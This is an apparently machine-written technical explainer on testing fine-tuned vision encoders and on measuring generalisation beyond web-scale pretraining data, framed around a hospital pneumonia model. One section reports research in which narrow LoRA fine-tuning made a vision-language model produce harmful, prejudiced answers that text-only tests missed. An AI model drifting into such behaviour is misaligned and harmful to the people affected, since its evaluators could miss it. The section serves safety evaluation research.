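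| SigLIP | 60.6% | −21.3 | −47.4 | −4.3 | −1.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 59.3% | −25.7 | −20.7 | −7.3 | −3.1 |

CLIP models pretrained on more data were more accurate before fine-tuning but lost more accuracy after it. The fine-tuned LAION-2B model averaged 16.1%, about half the accuracy of the fine-tuned LAION-100M model, which had been much weaker beforehand. Models trained on class labels instead of captions did not collapse in this way.

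These losses depend heavily on the training settings, so they do not measure a fixed weakness of each encoder. In a version of the test where the LAION-2B model had first trained on ImageNet, full fine-tuning led to a loss of 38.1 points, but switching the optimiser to AdamW and using a low learning rate reduced the loss to 4.8. LoRA lost only 3.6 points in that version, although it had been the worst method for the same encoder in the table. However, LAION-2B and OpenAI's CLIP data remained the two least robust starting points even with the gentler settings.

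Hwang and colleagues identify the small size of the fine-tuning dataset as a major cause of lost accuracy, since the LAION-2B model lost more accuracy when it trained on fewer images per class. A hospital with a few thousand labelled X-rays has a small dataset by this standard.

Results for the DINO family are mixed. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes fine-tuning DINOv3 on 360,000 real and 360,000 generated images. On images from other generators, probes on the fine-tuned encoder were 74.5% to 75.1% accurate, compared with 75.0% for a probe on the frozen encoder, so the extra training brought no benefit. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning at finding manipulated parts of photographs, at every model size. The gap was about 2 points of F1 with a large and varied training set, and wider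 when data were scarce.

Continued training without labels can also improve or worsen a model's results. *LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) found that continuing to train DINOv2 on driving images improved its results on similar images but worsened them on other datasets. By contrast, when Gardès and colleagues applied their metadata-guided training to SigLIP 2, accuracy on the worst group of satellite images rose from 30.0% to 36.8%. The effect of adaptation on a new dataset varies too much to predict from published results, so it has to be measured.

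### Counting flips on the same images

An encoder alone does not output diagnoses, so the pneumonia model cannot be compared with it directly. A natural baseline is a linear probe on the frozen encoder, which is how Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3's classification. A developer who retrains an encoder should be able to show that the retrained version beats the frozen one.

Suppose the second hospital runs both models on 1,000 labelled X-rays, each from a different patient. The probe is right on 88% and the LoRA model on 91%.

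| | LoRA model right | LoRA model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 840 | 40 |
| **Probe wrong** | 70 | 50 |

The LoRA model fixes 70 of the probe's errors and makes 40 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the fixes positive flips and the new errors negative flips. It defines the negative flip rate as the share of all images that go from right to wrong, which is 4.0% here. The 40 new errors are 4.5% of the 880 X-rays that the probe got right.

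McNemar's test shows whether the gain could be due to chance. It ignores the 890 X-rays on which the models are both right or both wrong. If neither model were more accurate, the remaining 110 would be equally likely to flip either way. With b errors fixed and c new ones, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 40)² / 110 ≈ 8.2.

A value this high would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the LoRA model is very probably more accurate on this kind of X-ray. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1 to 5 percentage points. The test assumes that the images are independent, so each patient contributes only one.

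The adapted model can be unsuitable even if its gain in accuracy is real. Suppose that 300 of the patients have pneumonia and that the probe misses 30 of them and raises 90 false alarms. The 70 errors that the LoRA model fixes are 62 false alarms and 8 missed pneumonias, and its 40 new errors are 22 false alarms and 18 missed pneumonias. Specificity rises from 87% to 93%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%, below the hospital's minimum of 90%. Lowering the score at which the LoRA model flags an X-ray might solve this, so the staff should compare the models at the same specificity before rejecting either.

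Some predictions would flip after any retraining, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with different seeds showed. The developers can repeat the LoRA adaptation with a new seed and look for X-rays that both adapted versions get wrong and the probe gets right. These errors are more likely to come from the adaptation itself. If many of these X-rays share a property, such as a pacemaker, the staff can test the model on new X-rays with that property.

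Negative flips are also a risk in later updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that they are most likely when developers add new classes, because the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class tends to shrink. If the hospital later asks for COVID-19 as a separate class, it should check whether the model still recognises the pneumonia cases it used to recognise.

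### Comparing robustness, confidence and general abilities

The two models can also be compared on altered images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends flips to robustness, since a new model may be less robust than the old one on particular images even if it is more robust on average. The hospital can count the X-rays that both models initially get right but on which only the LoRA model changes its answer when the corner marker is removed. If there are many such X-rays, LoRA has probably increased the model's reliance on the marker. If the probe changes its answer just as often, retraining the encoder is probably not the cause, and the developers should look at the source data or the original encoder.

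The hospital should also compare the two models' confidence. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest class scores. On ImageNet, the gap was larger for a CLIP model with a retrained final layer than for zero-shot CLIP, but under distribution shift the zero-shot model generally had the larger gap. Each model tends to be more confident where it is more accurate, which may help to explain why combining them works. A model with a large gap can still be wrong, so the hospital should measure both models' calibration on its own labelled X-rays.

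The adapted model may also have lost abilities that the labelled test does not cover. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model to recognise 196 types of car, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.6% to 6.8%. A hospital does not need its pneumonia model to recognise everyday objects, but if it also wants to use the same encoder to find pacemakers or fluid around the lungs, it should retest those tasks with both the original and adapted versions.

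After adaptation, an encoder can score low on an old task even if it still holds the information the task needs. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mai and colleagues, which found that much of the drop in performance on classes missing from the fine-tuning data came from badly scaled class scores and could be recovered by correcting them. Training a new probe for the old task on both the original and adapted encoders can help distinguish lost information from badly scaled scores. If the probe works well on the adapted encoder, the embeddings still contain what the task needs.

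The retest should include images from a shifted distribution. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that several studies report almost no forgetting in models that control robots, but that none of these studies checked whether the old skills still worked under a distribution shift.

### Which visual concepts change

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite embeddings as sums of a few recurring directions, can show in more detail what adaptation does. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder for CLIP with 49,152 directions. It works on each image patch separately, so it can show where a concept appears. One direction, for example, responds to the printed word "milk".

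The team compared CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe, a method that keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds a few learned inputs to its image and text encoders. For each class in 11 datasets, they found the directions that were active most often in each version. Adaptation might make the model respond to new concepts, or it might change which classes the model connects to the concepts it already used.

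| Dataset | Accuracy before → after | Concepts strong in both | Lost | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 56.3% → 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.6% → 81.1% | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% → 75.2% | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% → 73.1% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

The counts are averages per class. On the flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with almost no change in the most active concepts, so most of the gain must have come from connecting those concepts to the right classes. EuroSAT was the main exception. Satellite images differ more from typical web photographs, and X-rays might well behave the same way.

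MaPLe trained a model on only half the classes in each dataset. After training, the model's accuracy on the other half fell from 62.4% to 55.8% for EuroSAT and from 66.5% to 60.6% for a set of car photographs, although it rose for several other datasets. A model can therefore lose old abilities even when the concepts stay the same.

These results may not apply to LoRA or to full fine-tuning, which Lim and colleagues leave to future work. MaPLe keeps CLIP's weights unchanged, which let them use one autoencoder for both versions but also limits how far the concepts can change. The autoencoder only approximates CLIP's internal values, and replacing those values with its output lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%. If the pneumonia developers trained an autoencoder on their original encoder, they would first need to check that it still reconstructed the adapted encoder's internal values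 well. They could then look for directions that became more influential, such as one for metal tokens, and test them by editing X-rays.

Other methods measure changes inside the model without identifying concepts. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) tracks how far fine-tuning moves CLIP's attention maps from those of the original model. Such measurements may not reveal the cause of a problem. For example, Hwang and colleagues found an unusually large change in one layer of the models that lost the most robustness, but robustness fell slightly more when they froze that layer during fine-tuning.

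### Loss of safety behaviour in vision-language models

A vision-language model that answers questions in words can also lose safety behaviour, such as refusing to make prejudiced guesses about people in photographs. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They tested it on 250 questions about unrelated everyday images and 150 unrelated text prompts. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful, deceptive or prejudiced behaviour. The researchers sampled three answers to each question and kept the worst score.

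On the image questions, the original model averaged 1.4. After fine-tuning, the average was 39.1 at LoRA rank 8, 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256, so the damage grew with the number of trainable values but levelled off at the higher ranks. Text prompts revealed much less damage. At rank 8, the fine-tuned model scored only 1.2 on text, so testing it without images would have missed the problem.

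Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from another field reduced the rank-128 score from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting the average difference between the two models' internal activations while the model was answering reduced the score to 50.4 at best. Neither method came close to restoring the original behaviour.

The exact scores deserve some caution. The study covers one small model, and the judge was instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt. The judge also gave 95 to an answer that described skydiving in an unrelated image, so some of the measured misalignment may be a loss of basic competence. The paper reports a score of 39.1 for training data with only 10% harmful examples, but this score and its margin of error are identical to those for rank 8, which may be a copying mistake.

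The study does not show that harmless data have the same effect. Every fine-tuned model in the main experiments saw some harmful examples, and the researchers used purely harmless data only to repair a model they had already damaged. A model fine-tuned on safe answers to the same questions would have been a useful control. However, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training data weakened safety behaviour in models that process sound.

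The hospital's pneumonia model only produces a flag, so it has no such behaviour to lose. If the hospital instead adapted a vision-language model to answer questions about X-rays, it could not tell from either study whether ordinary radiology data would be safe or harmful. It would have to ask the model the same safety questions before and after adaptation, with and without images.

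## Measuring generalisation beyond the training data

Even a good score on the second hospital's X-rays does not show what the model would do with images unlike any in its training data. Researchers used to measure this fairly simply, by training a model on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, and testing it on other kinds of image. ImageNet-C contains blurred and noisy photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the same classes as ImageNet, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of those classes. If a model trained only on photographs could recognise a sketch of a dog, it must have generalised.

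Web-scale pretraining data already contain the kinds of image used to test generalisation, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. Much of the evidence comes from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that drawings, paintings and similar images make up 8% to 14% of LAION-200M, a deduplicated version (16 to 28 million images), compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the corruptions used in ImageNet-C and easily found similar ones. A CLIP model that recognises sketches may therefore have learned to do so from the many sketches in its training data, rather than by generalising from photographs.

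Pretraining data can overlap with a test in two ways. In sample contamination, the pretraining data contain copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. In domain contamination, the pretraining data contain other images of the same kind, such as sketches of different dogs. If a foundation model trained on any chest X-rays from the web, a test on new chest X-rays has domain contamination, even if none of the test images is a copy.

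### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on sketches too. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues used in 2020, corrects for this. It starts from the accuracy-on-the-line fit for models trained only on ImageNet. If β(a) is the accuracy on a shifted test set that this line predicts for a model with ImageNet accuracy a, then

effective robustness = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

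The line predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with about 68% on ImageNet. A CLIP model with 69% on ImageNet and 50% on ImageNet-Sketch therefore has an effective robustness of about 36 percentage points.

This measure compares CLIP with models trained on ImageNet, not with CLIP's own training data. A model trained on millions of sketches would be far above the line even if it could not generalise to anything new. To find out where the 36 points come from, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model.

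### Removing near-copies of the test images

In their 2023 experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION as unlike the test images as ImageNet is. They first added ImageNet's training set to LAION-200M, then followed four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every image with a CLIP encoder.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the cosine similarity.
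3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

The table shows the new models' accuracy.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
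| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points and left an effective robustness of about 31 points. Near-copies and other very similar images therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. For each of the other four test sets, which contain photographs, pruning removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that test by less than half a point.

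Similarity to the training data still affects accuracy. CLIP recognised 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in LAION but only 35% of those without a similar image. The team also trained a model on just the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets. It did about as well as a model trained on all 200 million, so the other half evidently contributed little to these scores.

### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

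The pruning removed a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a test image, but kept most sketches of other things. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further and removed the whole domain of renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Natural images keep the fine texture of real surfaces, while renditions have flat or simplified textures. Collages and other mixtures counted as ambiguous.

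The team trained classifiers on these labels and set thresholds strict enough to reach 98% precision on a validation set. From LAION-200M, the classifiers selected 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. The team left out the remaining 127 million images, many of which were probably photographs that the strict thresholds rejected.

The test sets also needed cleaning. The team labelled 22 of 1,000 sampled ImageNet-R images as natural and 119 as ambiguous. Of 1,000 supposed photographs from another collection, DomainNet, 111 were renditions.

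The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives their average accuracy on the cleaned tests, which cover five sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

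The team's main measure is the accuracy of the LAION-Natural model divided by that of a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. The ratio was about 1 or higher on photographs but about 0.4 on most sets of renditions. It changed little as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The LAION-Natural models' effective robustness also fell on renditions, to a level much closer to that of ImageNet-trained models, but it did not fall on photographs.

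Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. This comparison matters because the LAION-Natural and random sets also differ in other ways, including how many ambiguous images they contain. The team did not control which objects appeared in each set, but missing objects are unlikely to explain the result, since the LAION-Natural model recognised photographs at least as well as the others.

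An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance, because the rendition tests have between 200 and 1,000 classes. Models therefore learn something about drawings from photographs. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

The two studies removed different images from the training data, so their measurements are compatible, even though the later study says that it directly challenges the earlier one. The 2024 team ran its classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from 2023 and found at least 11 million clear renditions left, roughly three quarters of the original number. A model could still learn what sketches look like from these, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two. The 2023 paper raises this possibility and does not claim to have measured performance on an unseen domain.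 Together, the results suggest that CLIP needed to train on plenty of drawings, but not on copies of the test sketches.

These experiments used one small CLIP architecture and one pair of domains. The stable ratio is a reason to expect similar results with more data, but 57 million images is far fewer than the 1,689 million used for DINOv3. Chest X-rays may differ from photographs more than drawings do, and in different ways, so the ratio of 0.4 should not be applied to them.

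### DomainBed and its two halves

Retraining takes a lot of computing. The 2024 study trained about 28 small CLIP models, which took some 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. An approach that needs less computing keeps the same model and divides the test images by how well the model had learned them before adaptation.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare training methods meant to help models generalise. Each of its datasets has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Researchers train a model on all but one domain and test it on the one left out. Using labels from the test domain to choose a method's settings would defeat the purpose of testing on an unseen domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to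 choose its settings without those labels.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared 45,900 trained networks and found that ordinary training on the pooled source domains did at least as well as the specialised methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. Later methods started from CLIP and scored much higher, up to 97% on PACS. But CLIP's pretraining data probably included paintings and cartoons, so the higher scores could come from that pretraining instead of the new methods.

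Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate these explanations with an alignment score. For an image x with the correct class c, this is

alignment = cos(image embedding of x, text embedding of "A photo of a c"),

computed with a CLIP model before any fine-tuning. A high score means that pretraining had already connected the image with its label. The team divided five DomainBed datasets by score:

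| Alignment score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Discarded, because too many labels were wrong |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | "Out-of-pretraining" |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | "In-pretraining" |
| Above 0.40 | Discarded, because the images often contained the class name as text |

They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to rise steeply around that score, and they describe the choice as somewhat subjective. They then trained CLIP on the undivided source domains with a range of methods. The table shows average accuracy on the two halves of the unseen domains.

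| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CORAL (makes features similar across domains) | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| MPA (averages the weights over the course of training) | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| VL2V-SD (trains the model to imitate CLIP's outputs) | 81.6% | 53.7% |
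| MIRO (keeps features close to CLIP's) | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood (keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did much worse on the out-of-pretraining half. CLIPood, the best single method, did no better there than a combination of two older ones. Ordinary fine-tuning scored lower than zero-shot CLIP on both halves. The methods that kept the model close to CLIP did best, which fits the team's conclusion that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and add little that is new and general.

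Even the good methods could introduce new errors. On the in-pretraining half of PACS, CLIPood corrected 70 of zero-shot CLIP's errors but made 179 new ones. On the other half, it corrected 62 errors, left 98 uncorrected and made 15 new ones.

### Whether low alignment means unfamiliar

An image can also have a low alignment score because its label is wrong or because the object is hard to see, and such images would lower any model's accuracy. Teterwak and colleagues checked the labels of 100 images per dataset in each band of scores. The next table gives the share of wrong labels among images scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, a band that covers most of the out-of-pretraining range. It also shows how accuracy changed from the in-pretraining half to the out-of-pretraining half for CLIPood and for the model whose training included the target domain.

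| Dataset | Wrong labels | CLIPood | Trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four styles) | 0% | 97.7% → 87.2% | 97.8% → 92.9% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 3% | 92.5% → 80.7% | 93.8% → 92.4% |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 11% | 78.9% → 33.9% | 81.6% → 48.8% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 12% | 90.9% → 63.9% | 88.5% → 61.9% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 23% | 63.5% → 19.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |

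Wrong labels explain only part of the fall in accuracy. On average, about 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, which would lower CLIPood's in-pretraining accuracy from 85% to about 76%. But its out-of-pretraining accuracy is 57%.

A stronger objection is that the out-of-pretraining half may simply be harder. The model trained on the target domain also lost 15 points on average, more than half of CLIPood's 28-point loss. On OfficeHome, both models lost about 27 points and CLIPood was slightly more accurate on both halves, so that dataset provides no evidence of a failure to generalise beyond the effect of difficulty. The evidence for such a failure comes from the wildlife-camera images, on which CLIPood lost 44 points and the target-trained model only 10. These images also account for about two thirds of the average gap between the two models on the out-of-pretraining half. The comparison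 cannot completely isolate difficulty, because the target-trained model also started from CLIP and may have inherited its weaknesses.

In most of the datasets, the low-scoring images also tend to have smaller objects, and many show several things at once, such as a car in front of a historic building. The classes "marker" and "toys" dominate the out-of-pretraining half of OfficeHome. Both words can refer to many different things, so the text may be as much of a problem as the images. But DINOv2, which was trained without text, also did much worse on these images, with accuracy falling from 87% to 59% on OfficeHome. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to similar web data in the two models' pretraining, though the images may also just be hard.

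The name "out-of-pretraining" is therefore misleading. The score measures how well a model had learned to match an image with its label, and the team points out that they assume nothing about why. They found exact copies of some target images in LAION. Computing the score requires the correct label, so the second hospital could use it to analyse a labelled test but not to recognise unfamiliar X-rays as they arrive.

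### Inventing new distortions

If the web already contains blurred and noisy photographs, researchers can test models on images altered in ways that hardly ever occur there. LAION-C does this with six artificial distortions, each at five levels of intensity. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and bottle, producing about 131,000 images.

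They tested 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For comparison, 19 people in a darkened laboratory classified 11,400 of the images, seeing each for 2.5 seconds and then having 2 seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels, with the highest score among the models the paper lists individually.

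| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
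| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best model overall, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human score on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and an older ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions in the table and easily beat them on the other three. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, because people had clearly outperformed models in similar experiments a few years earlier.

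The comparison has limits. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the best person on any one of them was the best of about six people. The models may also have succeeded without recognising the object. At the highest level, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models used the visible background instead. A model could beat every participant with a shortcut like this, such as identifying a boat from a strip of water. The models' mistakes also agreed only weakly with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of at most about 0.4.

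To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the team fine-tuned one model on 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers, from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. These gains also show how much a test score can rise when the training data includes the distortion being tested.

### How new the distortions are

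Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. One is that they easily found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. This is good evidence against using ImageNet-C to test models on unfamiliar images, but it does not show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from LAION. Photographic mosaics are a common kind of poster, and glitch effects are a style of digital art. The code for LAION-C's glitched images builds on a publicly available tool for making them. Such images may be rare in LAION, but a collection of that size could contain thousands.

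Models also find LAION-C harder, but this does not show that its images are new to them. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, accuracy is high for most models, while on LAION-C it varies widely. However, a photograph taken in near darkness is hard to classify even for a model that has trained on many dark photographs. The difficulty of LAION-C is also partly by design, since the team selected distortions that challenged models in early tests and set the highest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. Conversely, the luminance checkerboard looks very artificial, yet one model classified 98.6% of those images correctly. If difficulty were the measure of novelty, LAION-C would seem less new whenever models improved, even though its images had not changed.

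The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of the difference between two collections of images. It summarises the embeddings of each collection by their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes their spread:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two collections with the same mean and spread have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

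These embeddings came from a CLIP encoder, the kind of model whose generalisation the benchmark is meant to test. The distance can be small for an unusual distortion that barely changes the embeddings, and large for a familiar one that changes them a lot. The measure may therefore partly repeat the difficulty argument. It also compares whole collections, so LAION could still contain many close matches for individual LAION-C images despite a distance of 70. Searching for each image's nearest neighbours in LAION would test this more directly, and measuring the distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs would show how much of the 70 comes from the distortions.

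The fine-tuning result may be better evidence than any of the three. If a model improves greatly after training on a distortion, it probably hadn't learned to handle that distortion before. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-C would show whether the gain is larger for LAION-C. LAION-C is now public, and later web collections may include its images. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but nobody can easily enforce this.

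### An agreed distance from the training data

These studies measure unfamiliarity differently, and the measures can give different results. When Teterwak and colleagues split DomainBed by each image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION instead of by alignment, the accuracy gap between the halves shrank to less than 2 points on PACS. On VLCS, the less familiar half had higher accuracy (77.4% compared with 74.8%).

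Similarity to the nearest neighbour also ignores how an image can combine elements of different training images. A sketch of a dog may be unlike every training image, even though the model has trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. For the pneumonia model, an X-ray from a new machine might combine a familiar disease with unfamiliar noise. A useful distance would have to measure how much of that image is new without relying on the features of the model under test.

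If the first hospital shares its X-rays, the second hospital can measure how far its own X-rays are from the source data. For each X-ray in the tuning set, the staff can use several encoders to find the most similar source X-ray, then check whether the model makes more errors as similarity falls. If it does, low similarity is a rough warning that the model may be wrong about a new X-ray. The staff would still not know how far new X-rays are from the pretraining data.

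### Closed training sets

The LAION studies were possible because anyone can search the collection and train on part of it. A hospital can't do either when it adapts a model whose pretraining data is closed. It can still test the model on its own X-rays that are unpublished or newer than the pretraining data, since the model cannot have trained on them. But this only rules out sample contamination, because the foundation model may still have trained on thousands of other chest X-rays.

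Developers could help without publishing their training data by searching it for images similar to a proposed test set, or by reporting how many X-rays it contains. Such a count would depend on a classifier or an encoder to find the X-rays, so it would need an error rate, as the classifiers for LAION-Natural did. Of these methods, only a retraining experiment shows what the model could do without those images, but retraining the largest DINOv3 model for every suspected overlap would take far more compute than training the 28 small models did.

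### Artificial distortions and failures in use

Li and colleagues intend LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected conditions, but their experiments do not compare its scores with the failures of deployed models. One of its distortions covers images with coloured stars, which no X-ray machine produces. The benchmark is still informative if models that perform better on these images also perform better on X-rays from a new detector, but this has to be tested. In the blood-cell audit, simulated stains did not predict a model's failure on another laboratory's images, which is a reason for doubt.

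LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models similarly. Across 40 models, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.66, so the benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Some of this agreement probably reflects general model quality, because larger and newer models tend to do better on both.

For a convincing test, researchers would score many adapted models with similar accuracy on their source data on the distortions, then measure the models' errors at several new hospitals. If the distortion scores predicted those errors better than source accuracy alone, hospitals would have a reason to use them when choosing a model. If source accuracy varied widely, the stronger models would do well everywhere, and the distortion scores would seem to predict their success even if they added no information.

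## Software for running the checks

Open-source packages can do much of the routine work described so far, such as finding duplicate X-rays or running a model on altered images. No package below does all of it, and most produce lists and scores that a person has to interpret.

### Inspecting the dataset

FiftyOne, made by Voxel51, is a program for browsing and searching image collections. The user gives it a dataset and marks which images are for training and which are for testing. According to Voxel51's *FiftyOne Brain*, the leaky-splits check computes embeddings with a large pretrained model and returns very similar images from different parts of the dataset. It can also remove these images automatically, but the user should look at them first.

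FiftyOne can also plot the embeddings in two dimensions. In Voxel51's example with photographs taken from cars, selecting clusters revealed images with a hardware fault, with raindrops on the windscreen, or wrongly labelled as night. A person has to work out what the images in a cluster share, and the plot can only separate images whose embeddings differ. Voxel51's *FiftyOne Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.22.1 of the open-source program, from 28 September 2026, and version 2.27.0 of the commercial edition, from 18 November. FiftyOne has included DINOv3 encoders since version 1.22.0.

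FiftyOne looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with a model's raw class scores. The Python library Cleanlab also uses a trained model. *An open-source platform to catch all sorts of issues*, Cleanlab's announcement of version 2.6, lists wrong labels, outliers, near-duplicates and drift among the problems the library detects. If the hospital used the pneumonia model to find wrong labels and reread only those that conflicted with the model's output, the model's measured accuracy would be too high, for the reason given in the section on labelling.

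DataEval, a library for analysing computer vision datasets, looks for label errors using embeddings and labels, without the tested model's predictions. For each image, it divides the average distance to the 50 nearest neighbours in the same class by the average distance to the 50 nearest in other classes. DataEval's *Data Integrity* calls a ratio of 1 or more strong evidence of a labelling problem. That claim is too strong for the hospital's data, which has 700 X-rays without pneumonia and 300 with it. If the embeddings held no information about pneumonia, an X-ray's 50 nearest neighbours among the 700 would tend to be closer than its 50 nearest among the 300. Most pneumonia X-rays would then have a ratio above 1, even if every label were right.

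DataEval finds duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each image. One kind of hash matches only identical images, while another also matches copies that are slightly cropped or differ in compression or brightness. Neither will match two X-rays of one patient taken on different days, so the hospital still needs patient numbers to separate its tuning and test sets.

DataEval also measures whether labels are associated with metadata. Its balance score for a label Y and a categorical factor M, such as the type of machine, is

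balance = I(Y; M) / min(H(Y), H(M)).

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about Y. H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty in one variable alone. The score is 0 if M and Y are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other.

A strong shortcut can have a low balance score. Suppose portable machines took half of the first hospital's pneumonia X-rays and 15% of its other X-rays. Since 10% of all its X-rays show pneumonia, the pneumonia rate is 27% among portable X-rays and 6% among the rest, but the balance score is only 0.09. An experimental alternative called parity would give about 0.27, and DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* gives 0.3 as the default threshold for flagging a factor. The developers should therefore look at the rates as well as the scores.

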